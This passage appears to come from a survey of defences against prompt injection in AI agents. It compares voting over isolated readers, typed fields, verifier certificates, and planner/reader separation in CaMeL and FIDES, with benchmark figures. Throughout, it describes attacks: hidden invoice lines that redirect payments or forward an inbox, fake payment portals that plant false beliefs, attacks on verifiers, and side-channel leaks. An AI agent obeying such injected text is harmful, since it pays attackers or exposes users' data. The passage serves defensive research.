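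The framework is a definition, not a proof that any system is secure. It relies on oracle functions, ideal procedures that return the correct answer to questions such as which input caused an action or whether the action serves the goal. Real systems can only approximate them. A policy gate can check identities and permissions against records, but deciding whether an action serves a goal requires judgement. Designers usually leave that decision to another language model, which reintroduces the weakness of guardian models.

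Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions can miss dangerous combinations of actions. An agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later change the folder's settings so that anyone can read the file. Each step could serve the task, but together they expose the file. To catch this, a gate would have to track how the whole system changes as the agent works.

The assumption most likely to fail is that somebody can identify which text caused an action. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and say that current methods can do it only coarsely. Dongol's approach avoids having to identify the text by comparing what two agents reveal, but this works only because the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted.

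## Combining separately read inputs so that one bad source cannot decide

When a model reads everything in one context, nobody can reliably tell which text caused its output. Separated interpretation makes this much easier, because each source has its own model call and the software can track which source produced each value. The software must still combine those values into one decision, and the fusion rule determines how much a single dishonest source can affect it. A vote follows the majority of sources, a typed field limits what each source can express, and a veto lets any one source stop the action.

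### Votes over isolated readings

The voting method comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers a question from the passages it finds. Ordinary RAG puts all the passages into one prompt, so a single malicious passage can control the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It divides the passages into groups, has the model answer the question once for each group, and combines the answers. With one passage per group, this is the map-reduce pattern with a vote as the reduce step.

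For multiple-choice questions, the security proof is a matter of counting. Suppose ten isolated readers vote on an answer, and nine choose A while one chooses B. An attacker who controls three of the ten documents can at worst switch three votes from A to B. The result is then 6 to 4, and A still wins. Each switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so the margin shrinks by two. If the attacker corrupts c readers, the answer stands whenever

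votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2c.

In the example, the margin of 8 exceeds 6, so three corrupted readers cannot change the result, but four could force a 5–5 tie. Xiang and colleagues apply the condition only to the votes the attacker has not touched, and require the winner to lead among them by more than c, the number of corrupted votes. The two conditions give the same result in the worst case, where the seven untouched votes split 6 to 1 and the lead of 5 exceeds 3.

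This argument holds whatever the malicious passages contain. Even if an injection completely controls its reader and the attacker knows every detail of the defence, that reader still has only one vote.

The inequality also applies to votes that may already be corrupted, which is useful because a live system can't tell whether they are. If the winner leads by more than 2c, restoring any c votes to what they would have been can't change the winner. A system could act only when the margin is that wide and otherwise stop. However, a wide margin shows only that a few bad sources didn't decide the result. If the model misreads all ten documents in the same way, all ten votes will go to the same wrong answer.

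Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG handles this in two ways. In the first, software extracts keywords from each isolated answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. To certify the result, the software finds which keywords the attacker could add or remove with c votes, tries every combination of them, and checks that the model's answer is right each time.

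In the second, the readers write one answer together, token by token. The software adds up the probabilities the readers assign to each possible next token. No reader can contribute more than 1 to a token's total, so c corrupted readers can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most c.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on short-answer questions from the RealtimeQA set. The system retrieved ten passages for each of 100 questions, and in the attacks one of the ten was malicious.

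| | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | RobustRAG, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 69% | 71% | 62% |
| Certified accuracy | none | 38% | 37% |
| Accuracy under prompt injection | 5% | 72% | 57% |
| Attack success rate | 66% | 15% | 5% |

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the proof guarantees a correct answer whatever the attacker writes in one passage. Measured accuracy applies only to the attack the researchers ran. Against the best possible attack, the keyword method's accuracy on these questions is therefore between 38 and 72 percent.

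On the multiple-choice version of the question set, certified accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 81 percent accuracy without an attack. A plain vote is much easier to certify than free text, so systems whose readers choose from a short list have an advantage. Certified accuracy necessarily fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious, because honest sources no longer had a majority. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

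### Later methods, and a weakness in combining facts

RobustRAG reads each passage separately, so it struggles when an answer requires combining facts from different documents. Xiang and colleagues tested it only on questions that a single passage could answer, so their results mostly don't show this weakness. They suggested splitting harder questions into parts.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) later re-tested RobustRAG in *RAGSentinel*, using three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 55 to 57 percent correctly, compared with 71 to 76 percent for ordinary RAG. One malicious document still produced the attacker's answer in 19 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model and the attack. On MS-MARCO, another of their question sets, the range was 3 to 13 percent.

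RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues propose instead, filters documents before they reach the answering model. A separate encoder model reads the question with each document in turn, and software records how much each document shifts the encoder's internal state. The software subtracts the shift common to all the documents, then finds the centre of what remains using the geometric median, a kind of average that a minority of outliers can't move far. It discards documents far from the centre and passes at most half of the original set to the answering model. On HotpotQA, this reduced attack success to between 6 and 11 percent.

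RAGSentinel also has a certificate, but it rests on stronger assumptions. It requires that fewer than half of the documents be malicious, that the honest ones cluster tightly, and that every malicious document lie at least a set distance from every honest one in the encoder's embedding space. An attacker may be able to write a document that violates the distance condition, whereas RobustRAG's counting argument holds for any text. The surviving documents share one prompt, so an injection that gets past the filter is not isolated from the other documents. Attackers who knew the algorithm but had no access to the encoder raised attack success on HotpotQA only from 8 to 11 percent. Quan and colleagues leave open what happens if the attacker can query the encoder. When four or more of the ten documents were malicious, the attacker's answer began to appear more often than the correct one.

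In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a majority to combinations of texts. Their software turns every small combination of retrieved texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and picks one near the centre of the majority. This requires more than half of the combinations to be clean, which may not be true even when most of the texts are. If two of ten texts are malicious, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are. On MS-MARCO, with a fifth of the texts malicious, accuracy was 71 percent and attack success 1 percent. The paper proves a limit on how far an attacker can move the embedding, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Tan and colleagues say their defence is aimed at false information rather than prompt injection.

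All of these experiments evaluated answers rather than tool calls. The argument for voting also applies to an action when several independent sources contain the same detail needed for it. For example, Harlow Paper's account number might appear on past invoices, on its website and in a signed contract, so three readers could vote on it. But the amount due this month appears only on this month's invoice, so voting can't protect against an error there.

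Xiang and colleagues limit the number of corrupted readers by assuming that an attacker can get only a few pages into a search engine's top ten. This assumption doesn't hold for an inbox, because anyone can send ten emails. A voting system for email would have to give each author one vote, and would need a reliable way to tell authors apart.

Many actions, like the HotpotQA questions, also depend on facts from more than one document. Paying an invoice requires the amount from one document and the approval from another, and no isolated reader sees both. The re-test suggests having readers vote on each fact separately and using ordinary code to combine the results, instead of asking every reader whether to pay.

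### Typed fields that cannot hold an instruction

The dual-LLM pattern lets the quarantined model pass the planner a category from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to four types of data: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. A single value of these types can't carry an attacker's instruction, but a long series of numbers could, so the design also limits the length of any list of values.

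They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review separately and scores it from 0 to 10 on relevance and on how strongly it supports the product. The privileged model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of time slots.

The bug-fixing agent shows how typed fields can limit an attacker. The quarantined model reads a bug report and returns a category for the bug and the numbers of the suspect files and lines. A planner that has never seen the report writes three repair plans from these fields. A judge that has seen the report then returns only the number of the best plan. An attacker who hijacks the judge can choose among the three plans but can't add a fourth that plants a malicious file.

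Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in tests on 500 shopping requests, 100 pairs of people arranging meetings and 180 bug reports. This result excludes attacks that supply false data. A malicious bug report can still name the wrong lines, and the agent may then work on code that was correct.

The shopping agent takes the median of the review scores, which gives some protection against false data. If one reviewer in nine gives a product 0 instead of 9, the median moves at most to the neighbouring score, but a competitor who writes five of the nine reviews can set the median to any score. The privileged model also reads the rest of the product page directly, so the design relies on whoever wrote the product description being honest.

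Types restrict the form of a value but not its role in the action, so they would accept any well-formed account number from an invoice. In an example from *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the invoice may supply the amount, but the recipient must come from the user. More generally, the user and the developer must authorise the operation and its target, while untrusted sources may fill in other details. PROVISO labels text by origin and trains a controller on past outcomes to choose between the proposed action and an alternative, such as paying the right account. Because the rule isn't enforced in code, the controller can make mistakes that a fixed rule wouldn't, but it may also get the bill paid where a veto would only block the transfer.

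### Acting on a false belief

An attacker can lead an agent into an unsafe action without giving it any instructions. Suppose the invoice assistant opens a web page that looks like Harlow Paper's payment portal. The assistant concludes that this is the official portal and enters the firm's card details, as the office manager's request seems to require. A filter that looks for injected commands would miss this because the page contains none. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the model misreads a genuine page.

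Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, study this problem in multimodal agents, which work from screenshots and documents as well as text. Their design, evidence-carrying agents, doesn't accept the model's own statements as grounds for an action. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a click or an email.
2. An *action schema* lists the facts that must hold for that action to be safe.
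3. Separate programs called verifiers examine the page and issue certificates for the facts they can confirm.
4. A gate written in ordinary code compares the certificates with the list, and returns "allow", "ask" or "block".

Zhang and colleagues wrote five schemas, for clicking, typing, opening an address, sending and extracting data. The schema for a click requires that the button exists at the click position, matches the task and comes from a safe source. For an email, the schema requires that the recipient is trusted, the user intended the content and the attachments are permitted.

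A *certificate* is a record with eight fields: the type of fact, its value, its position on the page, its source, the verifier that issued it, a confidence score, the time and a trust label. For Harlow Paper's invoice, a certificate might record that the text reader found "£1,200" in the total box with 93 percent confidence, in an untrusted document. This confirms that the figure is on the page, but not that the firm owes it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses certificates to check whether an agent has finished its task, and likewise states that they show support in the agent's records, "not external truth".

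The gate allows an action only if a certificate with enough confidence and the right trust label covers every fact in the schema. If evidence is missing but the action is reversible, the gate prompts the user. If the evidence contradicts the action or a required source is unknown, the gate blocks the action.

Three verifiers look at each web page. One reads the page's code, another reads the text in the screenshot, and a third reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers supply to screen readers. The gate treats a source as trustworthy only if at least one verifier labels it trusted and none labels it untrusted. If two verifiers label it trusted and the third labels it untrusted, this rule blocks an action that a majority vote would allow.

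If any verifier can veto an action, a single honest one can be enough to block an unsafe action. But a single faulty verifier can also stop legitimate work, and an attacker who can trigger an objection can, for example, prevent a bill from being paid.

### Adding and multiplying the errors

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often a false belief can get an action past the gate. For an action a, let δ_schema be the probability that the schema omits a fact that matters, and δ_impl the probability that something bypasses the gate's code. For each required fact p that is in truth unsupported, let ε_p be the probability that the verifiers certify it anyway. Then

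Pr(a false belief gets the action allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p.

An unsafe action can get through only if the schema missed something, the code failed or a verifier was wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of those failures. Suppose δ_schema is 1 percent, δ_impl is 0.1 percent, and a fake payment page makes two required facts false, which the verifiers wrongly certify 2 and 3 percent of the time. The limit is then 6.1 percent.

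That figure is higher than it needs to be. The gate requires a certificate for every fact, so both errors must occur together, which can happen at most 2 percent of the time. The real limit in this example is 3.1 percent. The formula is useful because it gives each kind of failure its own term, which testers can try to measure.

A second result is that if several verifiers check the same fact and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them wrongly approve is at most the product of their individual error rates. Two verifiers that each err 10 percent of the time would both err 1 percent of the time, and three would all err 0.1 percent of the time. For three or more verifiers, the bound requires full independence, which is stronger than the pairwise independence that Zhang and colleagues assume.

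Multiplying the verifiers' error rates no longer gives the joint error rate when one attacker controls what several verifiers see. An attacker who writes a whole web page controls its code, its appearance and much of its accessibility tree, and can mislead the verifiers that read each of them. Two verifiers with 10 percent error rates may then fail on the same pages, which makes the joint rate 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Adding verifiers also doesn't reduce errors about a fact that only one of them reports on, because a verifier that reports nothing doesn't count as vetoing.

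In tests by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 coordinated attacks got past a pair of verifiers with known, unrepaired weaknesses, each of which failed every time on its own. None of the 300 attacks on repaired verifiers got through. These results show that each verifier needs to be sound on its own, but they can't show how strongly the verifiers' errors are linked. Two verifiers that both always fail, or both never fail, will fail together at the same rate whether or not their errors are independent.

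The broader attacks on the verifiers are more informative about the veto. The gate let through 15 percent of 1,500 attacks before four repairs and none of 1,700 afterward. In 400 of those 1,700, the accessibility verifier still gave the wrong answer, but the gate blocked them all, as a veto should. Undoing a single repair let some attacks succeed every time again. In a separate test, attackers who could alter the structure of a verifier's input data succeeded in 428 of 600 cases, though they would first have to compromise the system's own infrastructure.

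### How strong the evidence for certificates is

The main tests differ greatly in how much they demand of the design. The table lists them from least to most realistic.

| Test | Certificates | Unsafe actions executed | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 7,488 tasks | Assumed correct | 0 of 4,805 | 100% |
| 200 end-to-end tasks | From real verifiers, on constructed pages | 0 of 140 | 100% |
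| 120 browser tasks | From real verifiers, in a running browser | 0 of 85 | 85.7% (30 of 35) |

The replay, which Zhang and colleagues call a sanity check, provides the least evidence, despite having the most tasks. They took actions that GPT-5.4 had proposed on six benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and gave the gate certificates that they assumed were correct. A gate with correct certificates should block every unsafe action, so letting none through shows only that its code works as designed.

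The replay is more useful as evidence about warnings. With no gate and only a prompt telling it to be careful, the agent still carried out 51 percent of the unsafe actions that came from injections, and 86 percent for unsafe tasks with no injection. A warning to ignore suspicious instructions does little in the second case because those tasks don't contain any.

In the end-to-end tasks, the verifiers had to produce the certificates themselves. The gate allowed none of the 140 unsafe tasks, half of which used injections and half false beliefs. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7 percent. When the gate consulted only one verifier, 40 percent of the false-belief attacks got through. This is the clearest sign that combining verifiers matters, although Zhang and colleagues don't break the figure down by verifier.

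The browser test is the closest of the three to real use, and the only one in which the gate interfered with legitimate work. The gate held five of the 35 ordinary actions until the user confirmed them, because it couldn't verify the website's address. With only 85 unsafe tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.3 percent. The researchers built both sets of tasks themselves, so neither is an independent test.

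Zhang and colleagues also simulated attackers who saw the gate's refusals and could retry up to five times. None succeeded in 200 tasks, whereas an undefended agent carried out 47 percent of the unsafe actions. They don't claim that the gate would withstand new attacks designed against the verifiers.

For comparison, they had GPT-5.4 judge the proposed actions as a guardian model, in five versions:

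| Judge | Unsafe actions allowed | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 99% | 85% |
| Given the list of required facts | 91% | about 85% |
| Majority of five answers | 88% | 100% |
| Must give evidence for each fact | 85% | 86% |
| Asked to reconsider possible attacks | 79% | 71% |

The majority vote did no better than a single answer from the judge that had to give evidence. All five votes came from the same model reading the same material, so they tended to make the same mistake. Voting helps in RobustRAG because each vote is based on different documents.

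These figures are weaker evidence about guardian models in general than they seem, because the gate received labels recording where each piece of information came from, while the judges had to work this out from the text. When Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify the sources of 150 claims this way, it agreed with the recorded labels only a third of the time. The missing labels may explain much of the gap between the gate and the judges. The first judge assessed 500 tasks and the others only 200, so small differences between versions mean little.

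A further comparison used a judge modelled on Progent, a system that restricts an agent's permissions. This judge blocked all 40 standard unsafe actions but allowed 7 of 30 designed to mislead it. In four of those seven, the user's own request named a plausible but untrusted website, such as a fake site for paying a bill. The judge's reason for allowing these actions was that the user had asked for them. The evidence gate blocked all 30 because it checks addresses against an approved list. It would presumably also block a payment to a genuine new supplier until someone added the supplier's address to the list.

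The schemas may be the hardest part to extend to new tools. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write schemas for 12 new tools and compared them with 50 required facts that experts had listed. The schemas included 46 percent of these facts under strict matching, or 88 percent when facts with a similar meaning counted as a match. The gate never checks a missing fact, however good the verifiers are. Further testing and an expert's approval raised the figure to 100 percent, with under a minute of expert time per tool. But the score only measures coverage of the experts' own list, so it would not reflect a danger that they overlooked.

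### When the record itself may be slightly wrong

Even a certified value can be out of date or attached to the wrong source. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to approve a transaction. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, and the rules allow approval up to 0.60 for that source. But the system may have mislabelled the record, and the score may come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The score may also have risen by up to 0.10 since the system stored it.

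Checking each possibility separately finds no problem. If the source is right and the score has risen, the score is at most 0.56, below the limit of 0.60. If the source is wrong and the score is current, the score is 0.46, below the limit of 0.52. But if both errors occur, the score could be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, and the approval would be unsafe. The two checks miss this whenever the recorded score is above 0.42 and at most 0.50. In general, the width of this range is the smaller of the two errors, here the 0.08 difference between the limits.

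CAGE closes the gap by testing the worst score for every source the record might plausibly have come from. It allows the action only if all of these scores pass. If the policy exists as code that meets certain mathematical conditions, CAGE can check the policy itself. Otherwise it checks a trained model of the policy, and the guarantee is only as good as that model.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on real card-transaction data with a policy they wrote themselves. They looked at cases that were safe as recorded but could be unsafe given the errors the method allows for. A gate that applied the policy correctly to the recorded values allowed all of these, by definition. A language model with 32 billion parameters allowed 92 percent, and CAGE's exact version allowed none. The same problem arises with a real French rule on social housing, whose income ceiling depends on the zone. A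 gate that relied on the recorded values granted all 1,773 applications that qualified as recorded but might not qualify given the allowed errors, and the exact version granted none.

This caution limits what the agent can do alone. The exact version cleared 57 percent of ordinary card transactions and 46 percent of decisions on a telemetry dataset, and left the rest for human review. The versions that rely on a trained model cleared only 2 to 14 percent.

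The guarantee also depends on fresh data. In the card records, values drifted beyond the allowed 0.10 after about ten seconds. As the system accepted older records, the share of actions it wrongly allowed rose from 1.8 to 7.1 percent. The certificate covers one decision at a time and does not protect against prompt injection. Delattre and colleagues haven't measured how often such mislabelled records occur in deployed agents.

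An agent's memory raises the same problem. In an example from *SafeCommit* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete temporary files and email a note to say it has finished. The agent remembers that one folder is disposable and one address is approved, but the folder may now hold shared results, and an attacker may have planted the address. The agent won't delete the files while the folder may hold shared results, or send the email while the address may be planted. It then looks for a fact that would settle the question, such as whether the folder now points somewhere else. If it can't find out, it can move the files somewhere recoverable instead of deleting them.

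## Benchmark experiments on separating reading from acting

Typed fields and certificates limit what a reader can report, but a model still has to decide what to do with the report. In an ordinary agent loop, that model has also read the attacker's text. Several teams have built agents whose planner never reads that text, and have measured how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agents still do.

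The best known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains that the name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning". A capability here is a label that records where a value came from and who may see it.

### CaMeL: the whole plan comes first

CaMeL is a version of the dual-LLM pattern in which the privileged model writes a complete program instead of requesting one tool at a time. For the Harlow Paper invoice, the program might look like this:

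```
invoice = get_latest_attachment(sender="Harlow Paper")
bill = ask_reader("Find the amount due and the account", invoice)
send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The system then pays the bill in five steps:

1. The planner receives the office manager's request and a description of each tool, and writes the program in a cut-down version of Python. It never sees the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the invoice and stores it under the name "invoice".
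3. The interpreter passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only fill in the two fields.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. The amount and the account number both carry the invoice's label.
5. Before the transfer, a policy gate examines the arguments and their labels. If a sensitive action depends on untrusted content, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot's account of the design.

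Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the term *control-flow integrity* for the resulting guarantee that the agent follows a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Control flow means which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. If the hidden line in the invoice tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it has no effect, because no step in the plan forwards anything.

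The guarantee doesn't cover data flow, meaning the values that pass between actions. In the program above, the quarantined model supplies the account number, so the hidden line can still redirect the money to the attacker. CaMeL relies on policies to prevent this. A transfer policy could require that the account number come from the user or the supplier list, and the label on "bill.account" would then fail the check.

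In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The gap is much wider with some other models. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.9 percent with no defence. They allowed CaMeL three retries of a failed program instead of ten, but this explains only part of the loss, since the original CaMeL paper reported a completion rate of about 35 percent.

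Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A utility figure for CaMeL therefore means little without the policy setting, because CaMeL completes more tasks with the checks off, when an invoice can determine which account is paid.

### Leaks in the tracking

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL has side channels, which reveal private data without sending it. For example, if a program fetched a web page a number of times equal to some private number, the page's owner could learn that number by counting the visits. A program that stops with an error only for certain private values also reveals information about them, as does its running time.

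Garby and colleagues describe two more specific leaks. One depends on a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets two flags to "true". If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, it changes the first flag to "false". If the first flag is still "true", it changes the second to "false". It then emails an outsider if the second flag is "true". When the balance is high, the program never changes the second flag, so CaMeL doesn't label it as private, and the email reveals that the balance is high. The planner never reads the injection, so an injection can't write this program. The leak requires a plan that already has this structure.

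The other leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, but the retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. A single bit rarely matters, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues' solution is a small programming language in which every value carries a label that is tracked through every step. They gave machine-checked proofs that a form of noninterference holds for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. An agent they built in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its label checks were always on, yet it was about as useful on the banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies off. This suggests that label checks need not halve an agent's utility, although the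 two systems may not enforce equally strict rules.

### FIDES: one step at a time

A plan written in advance suits tasks whose steps the planner can foresee. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). It keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model picks each action after seeing the result of the last. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats CaMeL and FIDES as two ways to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

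Every message, value and tool call in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the data is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the data may read the result. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol can read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan can read another, only Bob and Carol can read a summary of both.

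In an ordinary loop with these labels, a single untrusted email would make the planner's whole context untrusted, and the policies would then block transfers for the rest of the task. This is much like Dongol's fence. FIDES avoids it by hiding. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then has three options:

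- It can pass the variable to another tool unread.
- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, and the answer goes into a new variable.
- It can open the variable and read it, after which its context takes on the variable's label.

As in the original dual-LLM pattern, a policy can let the planner read small answers, such as a yes or no, without losing its tools. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks whether any email asks for a meeting and, if so, creates a calendar event. They ran their benchmark tests without the software that enforces such answer types.

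FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of steps, secrets don't affect what an outsider can see. But the sequence itself may depend on a secret, so an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls may learn something about that secret. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would block almost every outgoing action after the agent had read anything private.

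### What FIDES achieved

The FIDES tests used AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and later o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES without its policies let through 21, and AgentDojo's own method of choosing the tools in advance let through 20. With the FIDES policies on, no attacks succeeded.

That zero depends partly on judgement. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues dismissed after inspecting them. They excluded attempted calls that the benchmark counts even though the policy blocked them, and actions that the policy allows, such as creating a calendar event with no guests. They also excluded attacks that change only the text of an answer, such as making the assistant praise a particular hotel. FIDES isn't meant to stop those attacks, but they can still mislead a user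 into booking the hotel.

The labeling was also unrealistically favorable, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks uses it. A company that deploys an agent has no list of the attacks it will face, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would go straight to the planner.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, as an average over AgentDojo's four settings.

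| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no defence | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary loop with labels and policies | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, policies off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, policies on | 50% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's task completion rate is 8 points higher than the ordinary loop's under the same policies, or 16 points higher with o1. This shows that hiding data helps. But compared with an undefended agent, FIDES loses 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. When the policies are off, o1 closes most of the gap because it makes fewer mistakes with the variables. The rest of the loss comes mostly from the policies, which a better model can't get around.

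Much of this loss is deliberate. In 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks, but only 5 percent of the Workspace tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in a file. Once the agent opens the file, FIDES blocks a bank transfer whether the instructions are legitimate or malicious.

Hiding data can also lead to bad decisions when there is no attacker. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of each payment, so the planner saw only amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. The policy allowed this because the planner had read nothing untrusted.

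### Why the choice of action is safer than the values

In general, FIDES can require that everything about an important action be trusted. If ℓ is the integrity label of the decision to call a tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the call's arguments, the rule is

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T,

where ⊔ means "the stricter of". For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues relaxed the rule for transfers so that it checked only ℓ. The decision to make a transfer had to be trusted, but the amount and the account didn't.

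The relaxed rule would let the Harlow Paper invoice attack succeed. The planner has read nothing untrusted when it calls the transfer tool, so the rule allows the call even if the hidden line has made the isolated model return the attacker's account number.

The full rule would block this transfer, but it would also block every legitimate one, because the amount has to come from the invoice. An intermediate rule treats the arguments differently. Costa and colleagues suggest one for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text can come from a web search. PROVISO's equivalent rule for transfers takes the account from the supplier list and the amount from the invoice.

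| | Only the decision must be trusted | The account must be trusted too | Everything must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest invoice | Paid | Paid | Blocked |
| Hidden line asks for the inbox to be forwarded | Not forwarded | Not forwarded | Not forwarded |
| Hidden line gives the attacker's account | Attacker paid | Blocked, or supplier paid | Blocked |
| Hidden line changes £1,200 to £12,000 | Overpaid | Overpaid | Blocked |

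CaMeL with no policies belongs in the first column. In every column, separation protects the choice of action because the user's request is enough to make that choice. The office manager asked for a payment, not for the inbox to be forwarded, so the planner doesn't need to read the invoice to choose the action. Separation can't protect the amount, and the amount's label shows only that it is untrusted, not whether it is correct.

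AgentDojo's results mostly concern the second row. Its standard attack tells the agent to carry out an extra task, which an isolated reader can't do. An attacker who knew about the isolation would instead tell the reader to return a false account number. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore good evidence that separation stops added actions, but weak evidence that it stops false values.

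### How much comes from isolation and how much from structure

CaMeL and FIDES combine isolated reading with structured messages and policies, so their results don't show how much each part contributes. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested isolation and structured messages separately on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message.

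In the isolated version, one agent reads the emails and writes a summary but can't send anything. Another agent can send emails but sees only the summary. In the structured version, a single agent first turns each email into a record with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary and a list of action items. In the full version, two agents communicate through these records.

| | Successful attacks, out of 649 | Attack success rate |
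|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages only | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation only | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

The first row shows 100 percent because Cheng and Tsao selected only attacks that had already succeeded against the single agent. They tried 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the contest on a single agent running GPT-5-mini and kept the 649 that succeeded. The single agent's attack success rate across all 22,899 was 2.83 percent.

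Cheng and Tsao tested the defended versions only on the 649 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent. Language models are partly random, so some of these attacks probably succeeded by luck and would fail if repeated on the same agent. Cheng and Tsao don't report a repeat, so part of the drop from 100 to 14.18 percent may have nothing to do with the structured messages. Some of the other 22,250 attacks, which failed against a single agent, might still fool a reader that passes its summary to another agent. Cheng and Tsao rescale their results to the full set, which gives 0.40 percent for structure and 0.009 percent for isolation, but this assumes that none of the untested attacks would have worked.

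The difference between 92 and 2 is too large to be due to chance, so isolation did more than structure. But 2 and 0 could easily differ by chance, since even a true success rate of 0.6 percent would be consistent with no successes in 649 attempts.

The structured records were also a loose form of fusion, because the summary and action items were free text, unlike the numbers and categories in Jacob and colleagues' agents. In the full version, 63.7 percent of the records still contained some of the injected content. A filter looked for suspicious phrases, but Cheng and Tsao let every record through to count these leaks. The second agent could have acted on the injected text but didn't, which is partly due to the model rather than the design.

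The user's task was also unusually favourable to isolation because it only required summaries, so any email the agent sent was an attack. An agent that never sent email would have scored perfectly, and Cheng and Tsao report no utility figures that would reveal this. None of the attacks was designed to defeat the two-agent version.

### Clicking on a screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to isolate, because it normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The planner writes a program with branches for what it expects might appear on the screen. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another isolated call checks whether the description matches the planner's guess, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The call returns yes or no, and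 the interpreter follows the corresponding branch.

The plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that don't run.

To make this work, Foerster and colleagues dropped the policies. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but it is hard to write one for clicks, because a click at the same coordinates might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. Their agents therefore have control-flow integrity but no protection for values.

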